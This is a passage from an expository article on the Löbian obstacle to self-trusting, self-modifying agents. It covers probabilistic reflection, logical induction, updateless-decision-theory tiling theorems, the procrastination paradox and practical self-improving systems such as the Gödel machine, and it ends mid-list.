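2. T ⊢ P(0 ≠ 1) ≥ 0.99. This adapts the first derivability condition: whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a probability as close to 1 as we like.
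3. T ⊢ P(0 = 1) ≤ 0.01. Here we assume that T proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
4. T ⊢ ¬H(0 = 1). From line 3.
5. T ⊢ H(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. A conditional holds whenever its first half is false.

So T proves the conditional without proving 0 = 1. If we replaced H with □, a consistent T could not prove line 4, because it would then be proving its own consistency.

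Two of the derivability conditions used to prove Löb's theorem need some slack when they are stated with probabilities. If φ → ψ and φ each have probability 0.98, ψ may have only 0.96. The shortfalls add up, but this is harmless because we can make them small. The original proof breaks down because of the third condition, whose probabilistic version is that if P(φ) ≥ p, then for any q below p, the system is nearly certain that P(φ) ≥ q.

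Now assume that T ⊢ Hφ → φ, and let L be equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.99, then φ". The argument runs as before up to line 8, where it yields "if P(L) ≥ 0.991, then φ". We can replace 0.991 with any number above 0.99, but not with 0.99 itself. Proving L would require the conditional for 0.99, so the argument stops there.

A more careful formulation cannot remove the slack. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds to a minimal set of axioms the exact principle that an agent certain of φ is certain that it is certain of φ. The resulting axioms are inconsistent. Let λ be equivalent to "I am not certain of λ". If the agent is certain of λ, the principle makes it certain that it is certain of λ, and therefore certain that λ is false. Since it cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, it is not certain of λ. But this reasoning proves λ from the axioms, and the agent is certain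 of whatever they prove, so it is certain of λ, which is a contradiction.

### What is still missing

Suppose the successor in the register example writes a pair of numbers only if it assigns probability at least 0.98 to the sentence that they add up to 8 and multiply to 12. T refutes this sentence for 1 and 1, so the parent can prove, by the same steps as for 0 = 1, that the successor will never write 1 and 1. The parent could not prove this when the successor acted on ordinary proofs.

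However, the parent itself had to refute the pair, as with Rosser proofs, and there are infinitely many wrong pairs. An argument covering them all could start from the general claim that whatever T proves has a probability of at least 0.99, but T cannot prove this about itself. If it did, it could use line 3 to prove that T does not prove 0 = 1, and by Gödel's second theorem T would be inconsistent. A designer could try adding a narrower axiom, for instance that P is right about all finite calculations, but would have to justify it from outside T.

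T still cannot prove the full soundness schema, Hφ → φ for every φ. The five-line argument uses only the first derivability condition, so it works for H too, with a sentence K equivalent to ¬HK. A parent should not want T to prove the schema anyway, because about one in fifty of the sentences with a probability of 0.98 ought to be false. An agent that weighs odds needs to know that its successor's acts will do well on average. The failure of Löb's theorem allows it to believe this but gives it no reason to.

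### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Armstrong's argument also assumes that an agent can have consistent probabilities for sentences about its own probabilities, which is far from obvious. One problem case is the sentence W, "you assign me a probability of less than 30 per cent". If you give W 20 per cent, you can see that it is true, and if you give it 40 per cent, you can see that it is false.

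Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to handle such sentences in 2013. Under Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936, no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. They showed that such a language can still contain its own probability function, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

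Write ℙ(φ) for the probability that the system actually gives to φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) for the expression inside its language that refers to this probability. The reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The system assigns probability 1 to every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two limits. It need not assign probability 1 to a true statement that gives a probability's exact value.

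With this slack, W can have a consistent probability, which must be exactly 0.3. If ℙ(W) were below 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3, which is what W states, so ℙ(W) would be 1. If ℙ(W) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to W being false, so ℙ(W) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory. When ℙ(W) is exactly 0.3, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that its probability for W lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. It assigns probability 0.3 to the claim that this value is slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that it is at least 0.3.

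Christiano and his co-authors used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that one assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once. Their proof pairs each candidate assignment with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the true statements about the candidate's probabilities. The theorem guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own set.

Such a proof gives no method for calculating the probabilities. Christiano later asked whether a formula in the language could define such an assignment, making it reflective about its own definition and not just about an extra symbol P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses this question. "Limit-computable" means that a program can keep revising its estimates of each probability until they get as close as you like to the right value, although nobody watching can tell how close they are.

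A probability assignment that satisfies the reflection principle cannot give probability 1 to the statement that it does. A parent that uses such an assignment therefore cannot be certain that a successor with the same probabilities satisfies the principle. A weaker principle, which requires only that overestimates and underestimates balance, allows this certainty in some cases.

The other limitation concerns arithmetic. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* considers a sentence G* equivalent to "my probability is less than 1". By the reasoning used for W, its probability must be exactly 1. The system is therefore certain that P(⌜G*⌝) is less than 1 and, by the reflection principle, that it is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number meets all these conditions. The system is certain that there is a gap between P(⌜G*⌝) and 1, but it rejects every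 size anyone could name. The post proves that every coherent, reflective assignment gives probability 0 to any set of theories that are true of the ordinary whole numbers. An agent with such beliefs is liable to procrastinate, like the one in Herreshoff's sequence that was sure a search would succeed.

### A bet that is good on average

Even an agent with perfectly consistent probabilities cannot delegate as simply as an agent that acts on proofs. Suppose a bent coin lands heads three times in eight. A bet on it pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, so it pays $25 on average. An agent that declines the bet gets $20.

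The parent has an assistant that can see how the coin has landed. By analogy with the old rule, the parent accepts any suggestion that comes with a correct proof that its expected payoff is at least $20. The bet always meets this condition, but the assistant might suggest it only when the coin has landed tails and the bet will pay $10. The parent then gets $20 on heads, because no suggestion arrives, and $10 on tails. That averages $13.75, even though every suggestion came with a correct proof.

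This could not happen with a goal that is either met or not, because a proof that an act achieves G stays valid when the agent learns that somebody suggested the act. An expected payoff, however, can change with any new fact. Here the parent should have calculated the expected payoff given that the assistant suggests the bet, and that payoff is $10.

If a successor that updates on what it sees replaces the assistant, it expects $50 from the bet after heads and $10 after tails. It therefore bets only after heads, which raises the average payoff to $31.25. The parent can approve this successor without knowing how the coin will land if, given that the successor expects an act to pay x, the parent expects x too. This form of trust replaces "if T proves φ, then φ". It holds if the successor starts with the parent's probabilities, learns only true facts and calculates perfectly. A real successor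 doesn't calculate perfectly, and much of what it learns comes from further thought rather than observation.

### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a program whose beliefs improve as it computes for longer. Each day the program assigns prices between 0 and 1 to sentences, and a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

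Logical induction relaxes a standard argument about rational belief, which says that an agent is irrational if a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that is bound to lose. As Demski and colleagues explain, the argument assumes that the bookmaker knows only what the agent knows. A bookmaker who has worked out more mathematics can always take the agent's money. So a logical inductor has to be safe only from traders that can compute their bets efficiently.

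The introspection theorem describes how accurately the program comes to price claims about its own prices. If today's price for a sentence lies between a and b, and not too close to either, the program gives a price close to 1 to the claim that the price lies between a and b. If today's price lies clearly outside the interval, that claim gets a price close to 0. As the days pass, the margin needed around a and b shrinks towards zero, and the prices of these claims approach 1 or 0. The margin is the same kind of slack that blocked Löb's proof. For sentences like W, which refer to the program's own price for them that day, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a result similar to Christiano's, with prices that approach the threshold.

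The self-trust theorem concerns future prices. If n is today and m a later day, it states roughly that

ℙₙ(φ | ℙₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Here the bar means "given that", and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes as n grows". For example, given that its later probability for φ will be above 0.9, the program now gives φ a probability of about 0.9 or more. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a narrow ramp. The condition does not have to include the reasons for the later probability. This is close to the trust the parent needed in the coin example, in the case where the successor is the same program after more computation.

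However, an agent needs more than prices to choose an act, because it has to compare what would follow from each option, including those it will reject. Suppose the program in the register example wrongly believes that writing 2 and 6 would destroy the machine. It never writes them, so the belief is never tested. A trader who bets on what will happen if the program writes 2 and 6 gets the stake back when it writes nothing, so nobody can profit by correcting the price.

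The guarantees also hold only in the long run. The program can make any finite number of large mistakes and still satisfy the theorem, so the theorem gives a parent little protection if one wrong pair costs $1000 or one wrong rewrite is permanent.

### An agent that chooses as if in advance

Demski and colleagues approach the problem through decision-making, looking for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected payoff doesn't want to change itself. They say an agent at one decision trusts the agent at a later decision if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify that later agent.

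Many ordinary agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. In the problem known as counterfactual mugging, for example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees refuses. If it could have rewritten itself before the toss, it would have chosen to become an agent that pays.

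Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It calculates expected payoffs with its initial probabilities, so it hands over the $10.

A policy is a complete list of what the agent does after each possible observation. Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy with the highest expected payoff in a single step, so it has no later decision to trust. Its tiling theorem needs only one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, which is that the payoff depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent arrives at it. The payoff may be lower for walking east, for instance, but not for running on a particular kind of chip. For every policy that includes rewrites, there is therefore another with the same outward behaviour, no rewrites and the same payoff.

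The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each act separately, as the response to one observation, and remains uncertain about its other responses. This allows trust, but also bad coordination. Suppose that someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory in between but telling it which round it is in. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks it more than two-thirds likely that it presses red in the other round, its best choice in this one is to press red. It can therefore get stuck on red in both rounds, and would then prefer to be rewritten so that it had to press green.

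To exclude such traps, the second theorem assumes *Policy Coordination*: if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each act in it, judged separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own act. Together with fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too, because the agent's trust comes directly from a bold assumption that its own decisions are good, not from reasoning about how it makes them.

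### The third theorem and its assumptions

In the paper's third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. Suppose a robot can rewire itself on Monday so that it will open the left door on Tuesday. (The formalism doesn't represent time, only different observations, but the days make the example easier to follow.) The theorem needs five assumptions.

- *Limited Self-Modification*. A rewrite fixes the robot's act after exactly one other observation, and the act that it fixes is not another rewrite.
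- *Fine-Grained Fairness*. Rewiring on Monday to open the left door on Tuesday has the same expected payoff as pretending to rewire on Monday and opening the left door on Tuesday anyway.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*. The robot is certain that its act after each observation is the one that UDT 1.0 selects, but it need not know which act that is.
- *Action Coordination*. Consider all the pairs that consist of a Monday act other than a rewrite and a Tuesday act. The robot is certain that the Tuesday act UDT 1.0 selects is also the Tuesday half of the best pair.
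- *Faith in Joint Argmax*. Argmax is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. Suppose the robot knows only that on Tuesday it will do "whichever act belongs to the best pair". With its best Monday act, it must then expect at least as much as it expects from the best pair when it knows both acts by name.

The proof compares the rewrite with ordinary Monday acts.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth exactly as much as a certain pair, pretending on Monday and the left door on Tuesday.
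2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best Monday act, given that on Tuesday the robot does whichever act belongs to the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, "whichever act belongs to the best pair" can become "whichever act UDT 1.0 selects".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is already certain that it will do what UDT 1.0 selects, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary Monday act.

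So rewiring is worth no more than the best act that leaves the robot unchanged. The robot doesn't have to predict which door it will open.

Line 3 corresponds to the step that failed in the original derivation, from "the successor has proved its act right" to "its act is right". Here, the robot knows that it will do whatever its calculation ranks best, and concludes that the result will be as good as the best. Löb's theorem does not rule out that conclusion, but the robot reaches it by assumption.

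An agent with limited time to think could easily violate the assumption. Suppose that on Monday the robot values the left door at $20 and the right door at nothing. It can't check in advance what it will calculate on Tuesday, and it thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will rank the right door higher. It therefore values "whatever I select on Tuesday" at $18 and rewiring itself to choose the left door at $20, so it rewires itself.

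Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is rather strong and almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent need not know which action it will take, but it must either know that action's exact value or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

They also point out that the proof nests one expectation inside another, so it needs probabilities that refer to themselves. They could rebuild it on Christiano's reflective probabilities, but nobody can feasibly compute those, so the improved theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic. They consider the limits on self-modification obviously severe. Some limit would probably remain even in a better theorem, because an agent that learns from experience never sees the full consequences of a permanent change to itself.

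The theorem shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer a rewrite, so it might still choose one in a tie. The theorem also applies whatever payoff function and initial probabilities the agent has, so a robot that mistakenly thinks the left door is safe has no more reason to rewrite itself than one that is right.

### Making the agent computable

Logical induction handles both self-reference and limited computation, so it seems a natural source of probabilities for such an agent. But UDT relies on initial probabilities, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. The commitments an agent would have made using those prices would be arbitrary, and it would still be keeping to them later.

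Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has learned unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them too. It should pay if the chance of heads is at most 10/11, where the risk of losing $10 balances the chance of gaining $100. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody yet knows what properties a logical inductor's early prices would need for it to reason this way about mathematical discoveries.

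Another problem arises when learning includes further thought, because the agent's "observation" is then its complete list of prices. On any day, the inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that spells out its whole price list for a later day is far longer than any of them, so it has no price. Sam Eisenstat has proposed assigning prices to such long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on new evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further constraints, would allow a tiling theorem for an agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs.

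### Learning in place of faith

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript, is an attempt to weaken the assumption that the agent knows the value of its future choice. It has no named author and no sign of peer review, so its results need independent checking.

If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, the robot undervalues its future choice by at most that amount. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the other steps don't enlarge the error, so the robot prefers a rewrite by at most ε. In the example with the doors, ε is $2, which equals the advantage that rewiring had.

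The manuscript then argues that ε shrinks with experience. It uses a kind of learning agent, proposed by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer in 2023, that tests hypotheses about which act to take and what reward to expect. If the agent repeatedly faces the same decision and tracks its rewards accurately, its average shortfall from the best pair tends to zero. Errors in Action Coordination and in Knowledge of Decision Procedure add to the first error. Under further conditions on the agent's beliefs, they also shrink on average.

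One of these conditions is that the chance of each Tuesday act does not depend on what the agent does on Monday. Suppose that Monday act A yields 0.9 if the first Tuesday act follows and 0.2 if the second does, while Monday act B yields 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. A is better than B whichever Tuesday act follows. But if the agent always follows A with the second Tuesday act and B with the first, then A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8, so the agent will choose B.

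The manuscript offers two ways to do without this independence. In the first, the agent checks that its chosen Monday act would be best whatever the Tuesday act is, but it may then miss the best overall policy. This version also assumes that the act with the highest true value is not a rewrite, which comes close to assuming what a tiling theorem should prove.

Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every pair of ordinary acts infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It then learns the value of each pair directly and, by Fine-Grained Fairness, the value of each rewrite without carrying one out. This removes the assumption about rewrites, but an agent in the register example would have to keep writing wrong pairs at $1000 each, and an agent in charge of a reactor would have to keep trying the acts that make the reactor overheat.

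Both versions give guarantees about averages over many rounds. The agent may strongly prefer a rewrite in an early round, before it has learned enough, and one permanent rewrite could end the process that was supposed to correct it. According to the manuscript, the exploring version is useless to an agent that decides only once.

The results also cover only an agent whose later decisions use the same system of prices as its earlier ones. If the successor is a separate machine with its own logical inductor, the proof does not apply as it stands. The manuscript suggests borrowing a communication mechanism from *Communication & Trust* (Demski, September 2025). The parent would pass on which questions matter to its decisions and what standard the successor's beliefs about them must meet, rather than a prediction of what the successor will do.

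### The exchange of assumptions

Of the five assumptions behind the obstacle, the third theorem gives up two entirely and keeps the others in a changed form.

| Original assumption | Status in the third theorem | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Act-on-proof | Dropped | The agent takes the act with the highest expected payoff |
| Same-theory | Changed | The agent uses the same initial probabilities and the same rule at every decision, and is certain of the rule (Knowledge of Decision Procedure) |
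| One-rule | Kept for a short list of rewrites | Each rewrite fixes one act (Limited Self-Modification) and is worth the same as the behaviour it forces (Fine-Grained Fairness) |
| Goal | Dropped | All decisions share a payoff function, and choosing acts one at a time leads to the best pair (Action Coordination) |
| No-foresight | Kept for acts, nearly given up for their value | The agent expects its future choice to be worth as much as the best pair (Faith in Joint Argmax) |

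Requiring the agent to act only on proof was a design choice. Several of the assumptions that replace this requirement are instead claims about what the agent believes or how its environment rewards it, and Demski and colleagues do not construct an agent that satisfies all the replacements.

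## Checking that an agent does not put its task off for ever

A way around the Löbian obstacle can also fail by permitting too much. An agent that fully trusts its later selves can justify leaving a task to them, and each later self can justify the same choice, so the task never gets done. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Designers can test any proposed way out by checking whether it permits this kind of delay.

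### The button

An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice the next day with the same program. The agent presses unless it can prove that somebody will press the button on a later day. On day 0 it reasons as follows.

1. If the agent waits today, the same program will face the same choice tomorrow.
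2. If it presses the button tomorrow, the goal is achieved.
3. If it doesn't press tomorrow, it will have proved that somebody presses the button later still.
4. Whatever it proves tomorrow is true, so in that case too somebody presses the button.
5. Either way, somebody presses the button after today, so the agent may wait.

The agent therefore waits. The next day it goes through the same argument and waits again, and so on for ever.

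The argument uses self-trust only at line 4, where it applies the soundness schema to the later self's proofs. The other lines follow from the agent's program by ordinary logic. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, the fallback action is pressing, which has a value of 1, and waiting has the value of whatever the agent chooses next. Keeping the same program counts as choosing a successor, so the agent can approve waiting by the same proof that would let it approve harmless rewrites.

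Without the trust at line 4, the agent presses the button at once. Let Later(n) be the sentence "somebody presses the button after day n". Suppose the agent reasons in ZFC every day and presses on day k exactly when ZFC does not prove Later(k). Then Later(0) implies that there is a sentence ZFC does not prove, and so that ZFC is consistent. A ZFC proof of Later(0) would therefore give a ZFC proof that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. So the agent presses on day 0. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox.

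### Why every step looks justified

One commenter on the forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the argument is an induction without a base case. Each day's agent relies on the next, but no agent in the chain has to press the button. If the universe were finite, or if the first agent had chosen a kind of succession that must end, some agent would press it.

This explains why the conclusion is false, but the agent has still made no error of logic. Given line 4, line 5 follows, but line 4 is the false premise, because tomorrow's proof has a false conclusion. Tomorrow's agent makes no error of logic either, since it relies on the next day's agent in the same way. Each agent gets its false belief from the next, and there is no last agent with whom the belief could have started.

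The agents can reason in different theories. Suppose the agent on day n uses a theory Tₙ that contains PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, and let □ₙ₊₁ denote provability in Tₙ₊₁.

1. Tₙ proves that either the agent presses on day n + 1 or □ₙ₊₁Later(n + 1). This follows from the agent's program.
2. Tₙ ⊢ □ₙ₊₁Later(n + 1) → Later(n + 1). This is the trust axiom.
3. Tₙ ⊢ Later(n + 1) → Later(n). Any day after day n + 1 is also after day n.
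4. Tₙ ⊢ Later(n). This follows in both cases of line 1.

Every agent therefore has the proof it needs to wait. Since all of them wait, Later(n) is false for every n, and every theory in the sequence proves a false sentence.

This agrees with a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky reports in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from the December 2013 workshop. According to the theorem, if each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain extra elements beyond the ordinary natural numbers. In such a model, "somebody presses the button after day n" can be true because one of the extra elements serves as the day. The argument requires a formula of arithmetic that defines the series, and there always is one when a program can list the theories.

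### What the paradox and the obstacle have in common

| Feature | Procrastination paradox | Löbian obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in whatever a later agent proves | The agent has it | The agent needs it and cannot get it |
| No last agent | Needed | Not needed, since one handover is enough |
| A goal of the form "at some time" | Needed | Not needed, since the register puzzle involves one sum and one product |
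| Same theory for both agents | Not needed | Needed |
| Acting on proofs | Not needed | Needed |

The Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox share only the step from "a later agent has proved it" to "it is true". The obstacle arises when the agent cannot take this step, and the paradox arises when it can take the step every day forever.

The later self must have the same freedom to wait, though it can differ in other respects. A plain stack of theories eventually takes this freedom away. Suppose the agent reasons in S₇ on day 0, in S₆ on day 1 and so on down to S₀ on day 7, and then stays with S₀. Each agent before day 7 trusts the next one's theory, so it can wait. On day 7 there is no lower theory to trust, so the agent presses. The stack is unsatisfactory because it limits the number of rewrites, but the same limit guarantees that the agent finishes its task.

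Agents can keep passing the buck even if their future is finite, as long as their description of the world always has another day in it. If somebody unexpectedly switches such an agent off after a thousand days, it will have waited for all thousand. This answers another commenter on the post about reflective oracles, who doubted that infinite buck-passing could happen in real life.

The test also depends on the assumption that never pressing the button is a failure. In the register example, the agents' rule accepts the null outcome, so an agent that waits for ever still satisfies it. Fallenstein and Soares make pressing the button the fallback, so that waiting for ever counts as a failure.

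### Testing the ways out

An agent whose theory includes its own soundness schema fails the test. By Löb's theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so the agent can justify any act, including waiting. It would fail without the button too.

Herreshoff's guarded sequence also fails, although its theories are consistent, because each agent has the unconditional trust that the four-line argument uses.

An agent that fully trusts the next theory at every step is certain to fail this check, but an agent passes if its theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If nobody ever pressed the button, each day's agent would have proved that somebody presses it later. In a sound theory that conclusion would be true, so somebody would press the button after all, which is a contradiction.

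Fallenstein's sound sequence passes this check because it limits each agent's trust to Π₁ sentences. Later(n) is not a Π₁ sentence, so the trust axiom does not cover it and the argument for waiting fails.

The sequence of 1-consistent theories, which does supply trust for "some day" goals, needs more careful analysis. Suppose each agent searches for a proof only up to a time limit given by a simple formula. A finite calculation then settles whether it presses on a given day, so Later(n) is a Σ₁ sentence, and the four-line argument gives every agent a proof that it may wait. But a 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ₁ sentence, so some agent must press. However generous the formula, that agent's proof must be too long to find within the limit. This is a deduction from the definitions, not a published result, and it implies that the day on which an agent presses depends on how long the agents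 search.

#### Tκ

The following check of Tκ is also a deduction, not a published result. Later(n) doesn't mention κ, so an agent that trusts its later self's proof can conclude only "if κ > 0, then Later(n)". The agent needs Later(n) itself, but that would imply that Tκ is consistent, which Tκ cannot prove. The agent therefore presses on day 0 and passes the test, but it gains nothing from trusting its later self's proof.

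This fits an explanation by the user So8res in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*. An agent using Tκ thinks that its successors might be inconsistent after the κth step. This doesn't matter for its goal, which concerns only the first κ steps. Goals such as pressing a button some day are hard to state in this form.

The post's author had proposed a variant without that restriction on goals. The agent can ask a device whether κ exceeds any given number, and may act on a proof that assumes the answer. The device always answers yes, although the agent believes that κ is finite. Unlike Tκ with an added bound on κ, this arrangement doesn't lose strength at each handover. When So8res suspected that it was open to the procrastination paradox, the author agreed. (The author later withdrew the post's extension to infinite ordinals because of an error in its proof.)

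#### Probabilities

Giving up proofs does not remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano's system of reflective probabilities, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, fails in almost the same way as the proof-based systems. They credit the result to a 2014 note by Fallenstein.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a related argument that needs no logic of provability. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle. In borderline cases it may answer at random. Let bₙ be the probability that the agent on day n or some later agent presses the button. The agent on day n must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or wait if bₙ₊₁ equals 1.

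1. Suppose that some bₙ is below 1.
2. A press on day n + 1 or later is also a press on day n or later, so bₙ₊₁ cannot exceed bₙ and is below 1 too.
3. The agent on day n must then press, which makes bₙ equal to 1 and contradicts line 1.
4. So every bₙ equals 1.

If every bₙ is 1, the rule does not require any agent to press. The oracle can answer that somebody is certain to press the button even though every agent waits. Each answer agrees with the next day's, but none depends on an actual press. According to the post, the proof for Christiano's system is similar but not the same.

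#### Rules that only permit

The split rule for rewrites fails for a simpler reason, though this too is a deduction and not a published result. The rule allows a program that does nothing but rewrite itself, and keeping the same program counts as a rewrite, so the agent may wait for ever without believing anything false. A fixed checker has the same weakness, because it can block a bad act but cannot make the agent act. For a "some day" goal, the designer would have to make the agent press the button by default and specify when it may do otherwise.

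### Deadlines

A deadline ends the chain of agents. If somebody must press the button by day 10, the agent on day 10 cannot leave the task to anyone else. Its theory refutes the claim that somebody will press after day 10 but no later than day 10, so if the theory is consistent, the agent presses. Even Herreshoff's sequence passes this version of the test. An agent whose theory includes its own soundness schema still fails, because that theory is inconsistent and therefore proves the claim as well.

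The agents still delay because they trust their successors. In both descending sequences, the agent on day 9 can prove that the agent on day 10 will press, so it waits. The earlier agents wait for the same reason, so the button is not pressed until day 10, the last permitted day. An agent that used ZFC throughout would press on day 0, because it cannot prove that its later self reasons consistently. If the machine might break down before day 10, a designer would prefer the ZFC agent, unless the more trusting agent's goal takes that risk into account.

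The designer must also choose the deadline. One that is too early can make a long task impossible, and a late one allows a long delay. If the deadline is day 10 and the agent hasn't pressed the button by then, the goal has failed and the agent has no reason to press it on day 11.

According to So8res, a stronger version of Tκ that uses ordinals can express goals of the form "this must happen eventually, but you have a while before you must choose a deadline". The agent then picks the deadline itself, much as it picks a finite level in the infinite stack of theories, and it can pick a very large number.

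### Discounting

A designer can make later presses worth less instead of setting a date. Suppose that a press on day n is worth 0.99ⁿ. Pressing today, on day 0, is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.99, whatever the later agents prove, so a maximizing agent presses at once. For a satisficing agent with a threshold of 0.5, the discount sets a deadline of day 68, because a press on day 69 is worth slightly less than 0.5.

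The post about reflective oracles credits Fallenstein with suggesting payoffs that sufficiently late acts affect only slightly, which might allow a proof that agents with a reflective oracle behave well. The write-up of the variant of Tκ treats the paradox as a mild problem for a similar reason. The agents are safe if every history that fails the goal has reached some finite point after which nothing could make it succeed. "Never" goals and goals with deadlines meet this condition. The goal of pressing the button at some time does not, because even in a history where nobody ever presses it, on any given day somebody could still press it later.

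Discounting is a problem wherever the distant future matters. At one per cent a day, a success a year from now is worth about 0.026 of a success today, so the agent would choose one success today over 39 a year later. If every day offers the same reward, everything from day 459 on makes up less than one per cent of the total. A lower rate makes that date later but doesn't remove it. In the discussion of reflective oracles, one participant asks whether there is any length of time such that a wonderful human civilization that lasted that long and then died would be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. A designer who thinks there is no such length cannot use discounting without changing the agent's goal.

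Discounting also fails if the reward for the task grows faster than the discount reduces it. If a press gains two per cent in value each day and the agent discounts by one per cent a day, every day of waiting makes the eventual press worth more. A maximizing agent therefore never finds a best day to press, even if it reasons perfectly and trusts nobody.

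## Whether real self-improving systems meet the assumptions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the Löbian obstacle to stop anyone from building AI, or their formalism to suit a real AI system, so the fact that nobody runs an agent like A1 does not count against their paper. But anyone judging an actual design needs to know which of the five assumptions it meets, and whether it faces this obstacle or a different one.

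### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine comes closest to the parent in the derivation. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it can change its own software, including its proof searcher.

Even the Gödel machine meets the assumptions only in part. It needs a proof before it rewrites itself but not before it acts in other ways, so the act-on-proof assumption holds only for rewrites, and the one-rule assumption fails. It pursues high expected utility rather than a goal sentence G. It starts with one theory, but a rewrite could replace the proof searcher. The no-foresight assumption fits best, because its proof need not list what the new program will do.

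Demanding a proof also has a drawback that does not come from Löb's theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A new program improves on an old one if the new one scores 1 and the old one scores 0. The old program may score 0 because it runs forever, which no finite run can confirm, so no program can list all the true improvements. But a program can list all the improvements that a fixed theory proves, by going through the proofs. If that list left out only finitely many true improvements, we could add them by hand and get a complete list, which is impossible. So a machine that waits for proofs misses infinitely many improvements. It misses them because it cannot prove that the old program is bad, which is a different problem from the Löbian parent's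 inability to prove that the new one is good.

### Systems that test their changes

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have replaced such proofs with statistics and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score a system. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps Schmidhuber's aim but uses a different method. It works with coding agents, programs that call a language model to write and edit software. An agent edits its own code, and the system then scores the new version on a programming benchmark. The system also keeps an archive of earlier versions, from which the search can restart. The language models stay frozen, so only the code around them changes.

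A bad rewrite is less serious for this system than for the parent A1, which hands over control once. The archive lets this system go back to an older version if a line of descendants turns out badly. That helps only with failures that the benchmark exposes and that do no lasting harm during the test.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists STOP, which improves an optimization procedure, and Gödel Agent, which uses a language model to change its own logic. Both systems test changed code by running it, because proofs are unavailable. Another descendant, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, estimates how well a version's line of descendants will do. This is closer to tiling than a single task score is, since a version may solve many tasks and still build poor successors. But the estimate comes from samples and gives no guarantee about the next generation.

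#### Changes that need a certificate

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses statistics to try to recover some of the reliability of proof. Its design surrounds a frozen language model with two parts that can change. One part sets how often the model follows each of several short written strategies. The other, the harness, contains the model's instructions, tools, memory and step limits. A controller outside both parts decides which changes to keep.

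1. The model proposes the change.
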